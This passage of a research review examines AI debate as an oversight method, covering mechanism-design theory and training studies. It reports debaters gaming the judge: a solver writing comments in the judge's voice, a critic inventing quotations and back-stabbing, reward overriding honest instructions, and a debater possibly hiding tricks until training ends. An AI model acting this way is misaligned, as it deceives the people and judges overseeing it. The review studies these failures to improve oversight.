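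Camara and colleagues instead let the company and the regulator face a long series of drugs and learn each drug's quality after the decision. The drugs can arrive in any order, even the worst possible order. The company forecasts the next drug's quality from past results and treats the forecast as the common prior. It then chooses a trial that works well even if the regulator's response is only approximately optimal.

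This works only if the regulator behaves reasonably. Camara and colleagues start from internal regret, which is calculated separately for the rounds in which an agent took each action. If a regulator approved 100 drugs and 70 were bad, it has internal regret, because rejecting those 100 would have been better. They also require the regulator to use what it knows equally well under any trial the company might run, and call the result counterfactual internal regret. Without this requirement, a regulator with inside information could use it after some trials and ignore it after others, and the company couldn't work out which trial was best.

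If the regulator knows no more than the company, the company's average payoff falls short of what the best single trial would have earned by at most the order of:

ε + (1/ε) × (R + nδ^(1−n)/T^(1/4) + δ^(1/2))

Here R is the regulator's counterfactual internal regret, n is the number of possible states, T is the number of rounds, and the company chooses ε and δ. The comparison accounts for how the regulator would have responded to the other trial.

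The shortfall goes to zero if R does, but very slowly. With two states and the best choice of ε and δ, the bound shrinks like T^(−1/24), ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming that R shrinks fast enough. Halving the bound takes about 17 million (2^24) times as many rounds with two states, and about a trillion times as many with three.

When the agent may know more than the designer, the bound has another term that doesn't shrink with time. It measures how much the designer's payoff could depend on what only the agent knows. In debate, this term could be large, because developers want to use debaters that know much more than they do.

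Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, show that the forecasts only need to be right on average in situations that affect what the designer does or expects the agent to do. With this weaker requirement, the running time and regret bound grow polynomially with the number of states, rather than exponentially as in Camara and colleagues' mechanism.

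Their other improvement is to avoid offers that leave the agent almost indifferent. Suppose a worker can make an effort that costs him £10 and brings his employer £100, or do nothing and bring in no revenue. If she pays him 10% of the revenue, he only breaks even by working, so he might not bother, and she gets either £90 or nothing. If she pays 11%, he is £1 better off working, and she gets £89. Collina and colleagues call an offer like the second one stable, meaning that any response that would significantly hurt the designer would also leave the agent worse off.

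For contracts like this, which pay a fixed share of revenue, the designer's shortfall shrinks like T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the agent:

- **Low swap regret.** For each combination of an offer and a recommended action, the agent couldn't have done much better by replacing one of its actions with another throughout.
- **No secret information.** When the designer makes the same offer and recommendation, the agent's choices look unrelated to the state of the world that follows.

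Collina and colleagues prove that low swap regret isn't enough. An agent that could predict the state might do well under every offer but use its knowledge to help the designer only under some. Both papers also use mechanisms that don't depend on the agent's past actions. If the mechanisms did, the agent might accept a loss now to get a better offer later, and low regret would no longer describe self-interest well.

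### Rules that make learning converge

The regret conditions describe how an agent should learn. Other researchers have tried to design games in which many simple ways of learning lead to the equilibrium. *Supermodular mechanism design* (Mathevet, 2010) starts with a textbook mechanism that makes honesty an equilibrium but doesn't help agents reach it.

Suppose two residents, Alice and Bob, each report how much street lighting they want, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the council provides the sum of the two reports. The council also makes payments that depend on the reports, so that each resident does best to be honest if the other is honest. But if Bob exaggerates on average, Alice does best to understate by about twice as much, while Bob does best to exaggerate by as much as Alice does. Bob therefore tries to match Alice while she tries to do the opposite of him, much as in the rock-paper-scissors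 cycles of the previous section.

Mathevet's solution is to add another payment:

ρ × (own report) × (other's report − 1/2)

An honest resident's report averages 1/2, so the payment averages zero if the other resident is honest, and honesty remains an equilibrium. If the other resident exaggerates, the payment makes exaggerating more attractive. Giving Alice this payment changes her best exaggeration from −2 times Bob's to (ρ − 2) times Bob's.

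The table shows what happens if both residents start by exaggerating by 0.1 and each then keeps giving the best reply to the other's last move. Only Alice gets the extra payment, and the figures ignore the limits of the scale. In each round, both residents exaggerate by the same amount.

| Alice's ρ | At the start | After two rounds | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
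| 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

When ρ is at least 2, the game is supermodular, which means raising one agent's action never reduces the others' incentive to raise theirs. In 1990, Milgrom and Roberts proved that a wide range of learning methods end up between the lowest and highest equilibria in such games. If there is only one equilibrium, the learners reach it.

The last row of the table shows why too large a payment does harm. When ρ is 4, the game is supermodular but has another equilibrium in which both residents exaggerate, and they drift towards it. Mathevet looks for the weakest payments that make a game supermodular, because these keep the lowest and highest equilibria as close together as possible.

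He shows that a designer who can use payments can convert a large class of mechanisms in this way. *Finite Supermodular Design with Interdependent Valuations*, by Taneva and Mathevet, proves a similar result for agents whose valuations depend on what the others know. The payments don't normally add up to zero, though. Mathevet can balance them under some conditions, but his result requires at least three agents.

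Another approach is to make the game contractive, so that when the other agents change their actions, each agent's best reply changes by less than theirs did. For example, if Bob raises his report by 10, Alice might change hers by at most 5, and Bob would then change his by at most 2.5. The changes shrink quickly toward zero, whether the two reports move in the same direction or in opposite directions.

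*Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2018) presents contractive mechanisms for sharing resources over a network in which agents hear only from their neighbours. Each agent reports its demand and its best guess at everyone else's, and pays a tax on inaccurate guesses. The designer sets the tax and the allocation rule so that best replies bring any two sets of reports closer together. Agents then reach the single equilibrium whether they reply to the last round, to the last few rounds or to the average of all past rounds. In simulations, the distance from equilibrium shrinks exponentially.

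Agents may not manage to find their best replies at all. Cabrales and Serrano (2011), in *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics*, also consider agents who simply switch to something better than what they are doing now. They show that two conditions are both necessary and sufficient for such agents to reach the designer's chosen outcome and stay there:

- **No worst alternative.** The designer's choice never gives any agent its worst possible outcome. A rota that leaves someone with the shift they hate most breaks this condition. That person can't do any worse, so they have nothing to lose by trying a different strategy.
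- **Quasimonotonicity.** Suppose a family's rule for choosing dinner picks pizza. If tastes change, but everyone still prefers pizza to everything they preferred it to before, the rule must still pick pizza.

The same conditions determine when a designer can use strict Nash equilibria, in which anyone who deviates alone is worse off. The truthful equilibrium of the second-price auction isn't strict, because the losing bidder can lower its bid without reducing its payoff. This is how the price in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations could fall to 27p.

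Agents that learn differently can reach different equilibria under the same mechanism. Cabrales and Ponti (2000) analyse a mechanism in which agents who move towards their best replies reach the equilibrium the designer wants, but agents who follow another learning process may settle on a worse one.

### Evidence from people

Laboratory experiments mostly support the theory of supermodular mechanisms. In 2004, Chen and Gazzale ran experiments with a game they could make supermodular or not, and Mathevet describes convergence as strikingly better when the game was supermodular. In 2006, Healy tested five mechanisms for funding public goods, and people learned to play the equilibrium only in those that produced a supermodular game. In earlier experiments with another public-goods mechanism, convergence was also much better when the experimenters set one of its parameters high enough to make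 the game supermodular.

Abreu and Matsushima designed a mechanism in which agents can find the right answer by repeatedly ruling out strategies that are always worse than some other strategy. In theory this works for almost any goal, but it can take many steps of reasoning, and Mathevet reports that the mechanism did badly in experiments.

People can also have trouble when honesty doesn't depend on what anyone else does. A scoring rule pays someone according to how well their stated probability matches what happens. Under one common rule, a person who reports probability r wins a prize with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. For someone who believes that the event has a 30% chance, the options look like this:

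| Report | Chance of the prize if the event happens | If it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 91% | 79% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Misreporting a belief by 20 percentage points lowers the expected chance of winning the prize by only 4 points, and reporting 50% removes the risk of ending up with a 51% chance. When Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested a scoring rule that rewards truthful reports in 2022, people reported less truthfully when the experimenters explained the incentives. A designer who wants honest reports from people may therefore do better to tell them that honesty is in their interest than to show them the exact incentives.

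It isn't clear how far these findings carry over to language models, which go through far more rounds of training than any laboratory subject. But a small incentive margin, which makes honesty hard for a training algorithm to learn, seems to be a problem with people too.

### Mechanisms that learn about the agents

A designer may also have to learn. Peer prediction (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) rewards each agent for how well its report predicts another agent's report, but the designer has to know beforehand what the agents believe about each other. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies a designer who starts without that knowledge.

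In their example, a designer pays several people to label images but can't check the labels. The workers can lie, or label at random to save effort. The designer uses past reports to estimate how the workers' observations tend to agree, then chooses payments that make honest work the best option for every set of beliefs close enough to the estimate. This range of beliefs is wide at first, so the payments have to be generous, but it narrows as reports accumulate and the payments can fall.

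The order matters because a designer who cut payments too early could receive dishonest reports and draw the wrong conclusions from them. Han and colleagues prove that their mechanism keeps reports honest with high probability. Its extra cost, compared with that of a designer who knew the beliefs from the start, grows roughly as N√T, where N is the number of agents and T is the number of rounds. Running a hundred times as many rounds therefore raises the total extra cost about tenfold and cuts the extra cost per round to about a tenth. No adaptive mechanism can do fundamentally better in the worst case. But the agents in this model always do whatever pays best in the current round, rather than learning how to respond.

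In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023) train the mechanism against learning agents. A designer who tests rules on one group of trained agents sees only one of the equilibria the rules allow, and it may be an unusually good one. Zhao and colleagues therefore search for coarse correlated equilibria that are bad for the designer and choose rules that still work in those. In a simulated economy, this produced a tax policy that raised welfare by up to 15%, even when taxpayers behaved in ways not seen in training.

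A debate developer could apply this idea by looking for the least honest equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy, and then changing the rules to eliminate it. Finding the worst equilibrium is NP-hard in general. Zhao and colleagues give a fast approximate method for smooth games, but nobody has shown that debate is one.

### What a zero-sum debate can use

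Zero-sum payoffs protect debaters from the kind of exploitation that Braverman and colleagues describe. Their seller profits because each sale creates value that she can take from the buyer, whereas a debate creates no such value. Whatever Alice does, some fixed strategy would earn Bob at least his equilibrium payoff on average, so he earns nearly that much if he has low regret. Two no-regret debaters also can't both score above their equilibrium payoffs, because their payoffs sum to zero, whereas the two programs that split the market both did so at the seller's expense.

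The problem of the losing bidder does carry over to debate. If Alice has become so persuasive that she wins whatever Bob says, his honest rebuttals get no more reward than nonsense, and he stops learning to make them. Training each debater against weaker and earlier opponents as well would probably help, since random bidding at the start solved the problem in the auction. The random-ranking rule for verifiable evidence has a similar weakness. Submitting higher-ranked evidence never hurts a debater, but one who always loses can't discover that it helps.

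Supermodularity is almost impossible in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose that when Bob argues more aggressively, Alice gains more from doing the same. Alice's gains are Bob's losses, so when Alice argues more aggressively, Bob gains less from doing the same. Both can satisfy the condition only if neither debater's gain from changing strategy depends on the other's behaviour. Mathevet's extra payment can't fix this. If Bob funds Alice's payment, funding it gives him an equal and opposite incentive. If the developer funds it, the debate is no longer zero-sum, and the debaters may have a reason to exaggerate together.

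A zero-sum debate can be contractive, though. Suppose Alice overstates her confidence by a, Bob overstates his by b, and Alice's score is:

(b² − a²)/2 − ab/2

Bob's score is the negative of this. Alice's best reply is then −b/2 and Bob's is a/2. If both start by overstating by 0.4, each exaggeration shrinks to 0.025 in size after four rounds of best replies. The exaggerations shrink because each debater's penalty for its own exaggeration outweighs the effect of what its opponent does. But the judge can apply the penalty only if it can measure exaggeration. In an ordinary win-or-lose debate, a small change in Alice's strategy can change Bob's best reply to a completely different argument, so the game isn't contractive.

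A debate with only two outcomes breaks the first of Cabrales and Serrano's conditions because the loser always gets its worst outcome. A developer could get round this by making the penalty for a proven fabrication larger than the penalty for losing, and giving the opponent the difference. Quasimonotonicity is harder to satisfy. Alice and Bob both want to win whatever the facts are. Because their preferences never change with the truth, quasimonotonicity would require the same verdict whatever the truth was. A second-price auction avoids this problem because bidders with different values want different things at a given price. In a debate, the truth can affect the verdict only through something other than the debaters' preferences, such as evidence they can't fake or a claim the judge can check.

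Debate can meet the stability requirement in Collina and colleagues' work, because making an offer stable amounts to giving honesty a clear margin. The assumption of no secret information fits debate less well, since a debater is useful only if it knows things that the judge and the developer don't. The developer also can't easily keep the rules from changing in response to the debaters. If she finds that they have learned to fool the judge, she will want to retrain the judge, and a debater that expects this might hide its best tricks until training is over.

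## What happens when debaters are trained

Several groups have trained language models on the debate game, so that each verdict changes how the model argues next time. Ansh Radhakrishnan described an early attempt at Anthropic in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that this attempt brought no significant gain in the judge's accuracy, but they found a gain in their own experiment a year later.

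The debates used questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, played both debaters. One defended the right answer, the other defended the most tempting wrong one, and each made two speeches. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, partly because the ordinary version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

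The debater started by imitating transcripts of earlier debates. It then wrote two alternative speeches at each of its turns and continued the debate to the end from each. The researchers adjusted the model to favour whichever speech left the judge more confident in the debater's side. Each debate gave three comparisons, one between two openings and, for each opening, one between two replies. Two debates on each of 1,252 questions gave 7,512 comparisons, and the researchers went through the process twice.

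By the end of training, the model beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. When it debated a copy of itself, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often than when two copies of the starting version debated. So the advantage of arguing for the true answer grew during training.

Refutation had little to do with the judge's accuracy. Across all versions of the debater, the judge was right 77% of the time, compared with 75% when it read speeches by two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. Verdicts were equally accurate when each side gave only one speech and so could not reply. Training did change the use of evidence. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the version that had only imitated transcripts. A consultant trained without an opponent quoted 70% less, though this trend was barely significant. The result fits the earlier pattern for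 debates with a hidden text.

### A maths debate with a weaker judge

Arnesen and colleagues assigned the sides, so their debaters did not choose their answers, whereas Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, let the model choose its own. In their game, Alice solves a maths problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker model decides whether her final answer is right. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students.

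- **Debaters.** One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both Alice and Bob, with different instructions for each. Roughly half of the training data comes from each role.
- **Judge.** Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite decides, and it stays the same throughout training. On its own it solves about two-thirds of the problems. Alice starts slightly below that level and soon overtakes it.
- **Rewards.** The judge votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, which creates the same incentives as a zero-sum game.
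- **Length.** Both debaters can think at length in private, but Bob loses reward if his visible critique exceeds a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

The researchers compared this with two ways of training Alice alone. In one, the same judge read her solution without a critique. In the other, a program checked her answer against the correct one, which shows roughly how well training could go with perfect feedback.

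When Alice had only the judge to convince, she learned to exploit it by inserting comments in the judge's voice, as if the judge had already accepted her solution. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked early and then fell, a pattern researchers call reward hacking.

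With Bob in the game, her accuracy peaked higher and stayed near the peak:

| What decides Alice's reward | Peak accuracy | Right answers per 1,000 problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | 726 | 3 |
| The judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% | 747 | 4 |
| The correct answers | 77.3% | 773 | 1 |

Training on the correct answers got 47 more problems right per 1,000 than training on the judge alone. Debate training got 21 more, so Kenton and colleagues say it recovered 45% of the gap. That percentage is uncertain because it is the ratio of two small differences. If debate's true peak accuracy were at the lower end of its 95% interval, 73.7%, the share would be 23%. If the peak with correct answers were at the lower end of its interval, 75.9%, the share would be about 65%. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics treat several attempts at the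 same problem as independent, which overstates the certainty of their results.

They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, and this seems right. A developer who can't check the answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so she can't stop training at that point.

### What kept the answers accurate

Alice's incentive to be right is the gap between how often the judge accepts right solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones. The judge's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to this gap. Kenton and colleagues instead track the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the judge accepts right and wrong solutions equally often. The figures below are made up and assume that 60% of Alice's solutions are right.

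| Situation | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge's accuracy | MCC | Alice's gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge does well | 90% | 30% | 82% | 0.62 | 60 points |
| Bob gets most solutions rejected | 20% | 5% | 50% | 0.21 | 15 points |
| Bob almost always wins | 2% | 2% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Alice almost always wins | 98% | 98% | 60% | 0 | 0 |

A more accurate judge can give Alice less incentive to solve the problem. A judge who accepts nearly everything is right 60% of the time here but gives her no incentive, while one who is right only half the time can still give her some.

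In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily when Alice had no opponent but held up for much longer when Bob opposed her. Bob helped by pointing out steps that Alice had skipped or hadn't justified. He also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real, but this rarely won him a majority of the votes.

Part of the stability may come from slower training. To keep two-player training under control, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, to a quarter of its usual value. They also used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. Alice therefore had less chance to learn anything, including tricks, in a given number of steps. The three runs without Bob differed only in their random seeds, so none tested how quickly she would learn to exploit the judge at the lower rate. Slower training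 is a less likely explanation for the higher peak, or for why Alice's late solutions in debate lacked the tricks she used on her own.

Bob seems to need training too. In preliminary experiments with a fixed critic, Alice did no better than with the judge alone. A fixed critic was enough in Arcadia Alignment's experiment, but that experiment picked the best of up to 20 solutions, which can only find solutions the untrained model already writes fairly often. Long training can lead Alice to write things the untrained model would almost never write, and a fixed critic may be unable to counter them.

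Kenton and colleagues also repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. Accuracy on new problems fell, especially when the reward came from the correct answers. The ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily. They suggest that mathematical skill depends on the problem, while the judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next. If Alice learns to impersonate the judge on a geometry problem, she can do it again in algebra. So the ability to generalise, which may make training faster than the worst-case bounds imply, also lets a trick learned on a few problems spread to others.

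### A handicapped judge and dishonest instructions

To test whether debate could make up for a worse judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself. The judge's MCC held up worst when Alice played alone, better when Bob wrote a critique, and best when Alice could also write a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been under the ordinary judge with only a critique. The rebuttal made no difference under the ordinary judge, whose performance was already holding up.

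The debates themselves were less encouraging. With the handicapped judge, Bob mostly bluffed: he made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Alice used capital letters and accusations in her rebuttals. The extra turn seems to have helped because the judge went back to looking at mathematical details, even though neither debater had become more honest.

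In another experiment, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, sometimes clumsily ("Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer"). Training then raised her accuracy to about the same peak as under normal instructions, because right answers still won more often. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, since the model had never learned to favour wrong answers. Training also raised accuracy when Alice had no opponent, so the result shows that reward can override an instruction but is weaker evidence about debate. Jang and colleagues' worry that a model might avoid trying the behaviour that training would reinforce doesn't arise for a model that follows the reward this readily.

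The reward overrode honest instructions just as easily. Bob's standard instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded. He behaved the same way when his instructions told him to give the strongest evidence against every solution. This follows from the payoffs, since Bob earns whatever Alice doesn't and endorsing a correct solution only lowers his reward. An exact optimiser in his place would also stop conceding, unless the judge punished false objections.

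In their post about the work, Kenton and colleagues accept this. They compare Bob to a highly motivated lawyer and say he is allowed to lie, because after training the developer keeps only Alice's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. But Alice and Bob are the same network, and the post's main reason for using debate is that a model rewarded for cheating in training might become more willing to cheat in general. In half of the training data, this model plays Bob and is rewarded for whatever works, which included invented quotations when the judge was handicapped. The experiment measured whether Alice's answers were right, so it wouldn't show whether Bob's habits had spread to other tasks. Giving the two roles separate networks would reduce the risk but double the memory needed.

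### Whether the debaters had stopped improving

Kenton and colleagues had debaters from different points in training debate each other, because a steady win rate doesn't show that training has converged. Each version of Alice faced three versions of Bob: one from the same point, one from 5% of the run earlier and one from 5% later. Alice improved against a given Bob for about the first 40% of training, and Bob improved for about the first 25%. Neither showed consistent progress after that, which fits when Alice's accuracy levelled off. The researchers saw no clear cycles.

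This is evidence against the cycling described earlier. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the model from round 14 would beat the one from round 9 by about 0.84 points per round. If debaters cycled like that, later versions would keep appearing to improve against slightly older opponents. A very slow cycle could still go unnoticed, since versions only 5% apart would hardly differ.

The test can't show whether Alice and Bob were at an equilibrium or merely stuck. It pits them only against opponents from the same training run, so it can't reveal a strategy that neither of them tried. Freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob, as Buhl and colleagues propose, would be a harder test.

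A related experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that Bob could have been more useful. They froze Alice and used the true answers to reward Bob for assessing her solutions correctly, which he learned to do reasonably well. They then rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, and he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too stubborn or too erratic for him to learn what persuaded it. So a debater may know which solutions are wrong and still have trouble learning to convince the judge.

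The rules of this game make Bob's job harder than it is in the theoretical protocols, where a single flaw defeats an argument. Here the judge has to decide whether Alice's final answer is right, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. Even after Bob exposes such a step, the judge may have to solve the problem on its own.

### Word limits and game balance

The word limits were essential because the judge favoured length. In preliminary runs without them, Bob's critiques grew much longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed.

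Like the losing bidder in the second-price auction, a debater who loses nearly every time has little to learn from. Suppose 70% of Alice's solutions are correct but she wins only 2% of debates. Even if she won only with correct solutions, she would win just 2.9% of the debates in which she had one, so being correct would raise her chance of winning by less than 3 percentage points. Anything else that affects the judge could then influence what Alice learns more than correctness does.

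With a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, the game was balanced enough for both debaters to learn, and the results were similar, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Alice's accuracy stayed stable even then. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them. They also tried allowing draws, but in preliminary runs this did no better than leaving Bob out.

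A word limit is crude because it also restricts honest critiques. Bob may need 300 words to explain a subtle mistake in a long proof, but allowing him that many also gives him more room to wear the judge down. The theoretical protocols avoid this by making each claim small enough to judge separately. In this experiment, Bob had to choose one point, with no guarantee that the judge could follow it.

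### When the critic learned to exploit the judge

*Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with open models and a less reassuring result. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct proposed and criticised solutions to the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the same Qwen model as the debaters in another.

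The debates had either two turns, in which the critic answers the proposer once, or four, in which the proposer then replies and the critic speaks again. Each turn could be up to 768 tokens long, which is several hundred words. Each training step used 512 debates, and the published results come from a single random seed.

The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, both kinds of debate did better than training the proposer alone against the judge and worse than training on the correct answers. With the Qwen judge, which could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, all the methods did about equally well. This agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic has to be better than the judge at telling them apart, since a critic has little room to improve on a nearly perfect judge.

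In the four-turn debates with the weak judge, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It also learned to call a solution correct in its opening critique and then attack it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. Wells and colleagues call this the "back-stab strategy".

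The proposer could keep improving even when it nearly always lost, because training still favored right solutions as long as the judge accepted them slightly more often than wrong ones. The training method compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that earn more than the average. If the judge accepts only one of the eight, the method strongly reinforces that attempt.

#### Were the problems too easy?

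Kenton and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them before training, so it had little left to learn. They think this is why the experimenters had to weaken it by shortening its reasoning. On harder problems, debaters would have more to gain from better maths and critiques.

Wells and colleagues used two judges, which allows a partial test of this explanation. The exploitation was milder and set in more slowly with the Qwen judge, which was nearly perfect from the start, than with the Llama judge, which honest criticism could have helped more. If easy judging were the cause, the exploitation should have been worse with Qwen. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs also count against the explanation. Their problems weren't too easy, but the critic still came to dominate when the length of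 its output wasn't limited.

The length of the critiques is a more likely explanation. Kenton and colleagues allowed Bob at most 150 words, much less than the critic had here. The judge's strength matters too, since in both studies the critic bluffed more successfully against a weaker judge. Turn order probably contributed to the back-stabbing. In Kenton and colleagues' longer debates, Alice had the last word, so Bob couldn't save an attack until she could no longer reply. Neither study varied all these factors one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered.

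Easy problems may also explain part of the rise in accuracy. A model that can solve a problem but runs out of tokens could improve just by learning to be brief, since even a poor judge can tell a finished solution from an unfinished one. This explanation would fit the proposer's improvement with every kind of reward, but Wells and colleagues didn't test it. They also warn that they worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic, which may have made debate look better.

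#### Possible repairs

Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and having both sides make their final statements at the same time. The penalty would give the critic a reason to concede, which it lacks in both maths experiments. But if the debate's judge also decides which critiques are spurious, the proposer gets a new way to exploit the judge. Wells and colleagues aren't sure whether such patches would lead to a robust protocol or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

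Several judges might be harder to exploit than one. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that diverse juries could reduce the damage from systematic errors, and they tested panels of three to seven judges. No panel of AI judges was significantly more accurate as a group after the debates than before. In panels without diversity, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even when those with the right answer were more confident. In diverse panels, they gave up wrong answers more often. The experiment didn't train debaters to fool the panel, so it doesn't show how a jury would hold up against debaters trained to do so. It does suggest that adding copies of the same judge won't help much.

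### Prover-estimator debate with small models

In both maths experiments, Bob gains by attacking every solution. In prover-estimator debate, he instead has to estimate how likely Alice's subclaims are to be true. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to play a version of prover-estimator debate and concluded that it "consistently fails to elicit truthful or robust reasoning".

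Their main experiment used two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, as prover and estimator. The questions were about long texts, as in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, labelled the subclaims true or false. Training ran for up to 100 iterations and updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. This schedule matches Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to update Bob more often than Alice.

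Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy wavered around 60% with no upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's KL divergence, which measures how far its behaviour had moved from the original model's, stayed almost flat. Larger versions, with 3 and 8 billion weights, did no better. In a sample debate with the 3-billion model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the text.

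Guan and Hou attribute the lack of learning to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way gradient-based training works, and say that scale isn't the cause. Yet in their limitations, they say that small models and shallow debates probably contributed. They also say that the results don't refute the protocol.

The paper's limitations explain the result more convincingly than its diagnosis does. The prover was updated only every fifth iteration, so it had at most 20 updates in the main experiment, and the method penalised it for moving away from the original model. If the incentives had caused the failure, the prover should have moved towards some bad strategy, but it hardly moved. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies". The paper plans comparisons with direct answering and an older kind of debate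 but reports no results for either, so we can't tell whether models this small could have learned the task by any method.

The experiment also used different payoffs from those in the theorems. In the protocol, Bob loses exactly what Alice gains. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. If it gives a true subclaim 75%, for example, the penalty is (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. The estimator is penalised this way on every subclaim, whichever one the prover chooses to challenge, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

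This made the estimator's task easier in one respect. The protocol gives Bob a judge's verdict only on the last claim in each debate, but here he received a label for each subclaim. If he couldn't learn from that much feedback, the most likely reasons are that the models were too weak or the labels too noisy. Guan and Hou report that the labels varied from one check to the next. They propose fixing this first, then training the estimator by itself until its probabilities are reliable. That seems sensible, but until someone does it, we have no real test of whether debaters can learn the protocol's equilibrium.

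### Telling three failures apart

A debater can fail to learn, learn to play a bad equilibrium, or learn to exploit the judge. These failures have different symptoms, and reporting them all as evidence that training doesn't reach the honest equilibrium obscures which one occurred.

| Failure | Symptoms | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | The debaters' behaviour hardly changes, and new versions don't beat old ones | Guan and Hou's prover |
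| Bad equilibrium | The answers are poor, but neither debater can earn more by training further against a frozen opponent | None of these studies establishes one |
| Judge exploitation | A debater wins more often while the judge's verdicts get less accurate | Wells and colleagues' critic; Kenton and colleagues' Bob without word limits, and their Alice without an opponent |

When debaters fail to learn, the result is little evidence about a protocol's incentives, because the debaters never responded to them. The obvious next step is to use a stronger model or give clearer feedback. When debaters learn to exploit the judge, they have responded to the incentives, but the judge has violated the assumptions behind the protocol's guarantees. Better training would then make matters worse, since a more skilful debater would find the judge's weaknesses sooner. The designer has to change the judge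 or restrict what the debaters can send it.

Exploiting the judge can also be an equilibrium. If long critiques always win, Bob's best strategy is to write them, and Alice may have no effective reply. Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits may have been approaching such an equilibrium, but those runs were preliminary, and nobody checked whether either debater could still have improved.

Their main runs are the most likely to have reached any kind of equilibrium, because both debaters seem to have stopped improving. If they did, the equilibrium was only partly honest, since Alice mostly tried to solve the problems but Bob attacked right solutions as well as wrong ones. Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would tell the truth in every equilibrium, and this game doesn't meet that standard. Whether this matters depends on whether Bob's habits spread beyond Bob.

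Freezing the final Alice and retraining Bob would help show whether those runs reached an equilibrium. This would be cheap at the scale of Wells and colleagues' experiment, since they estimate that a 100-step run cost about $250.
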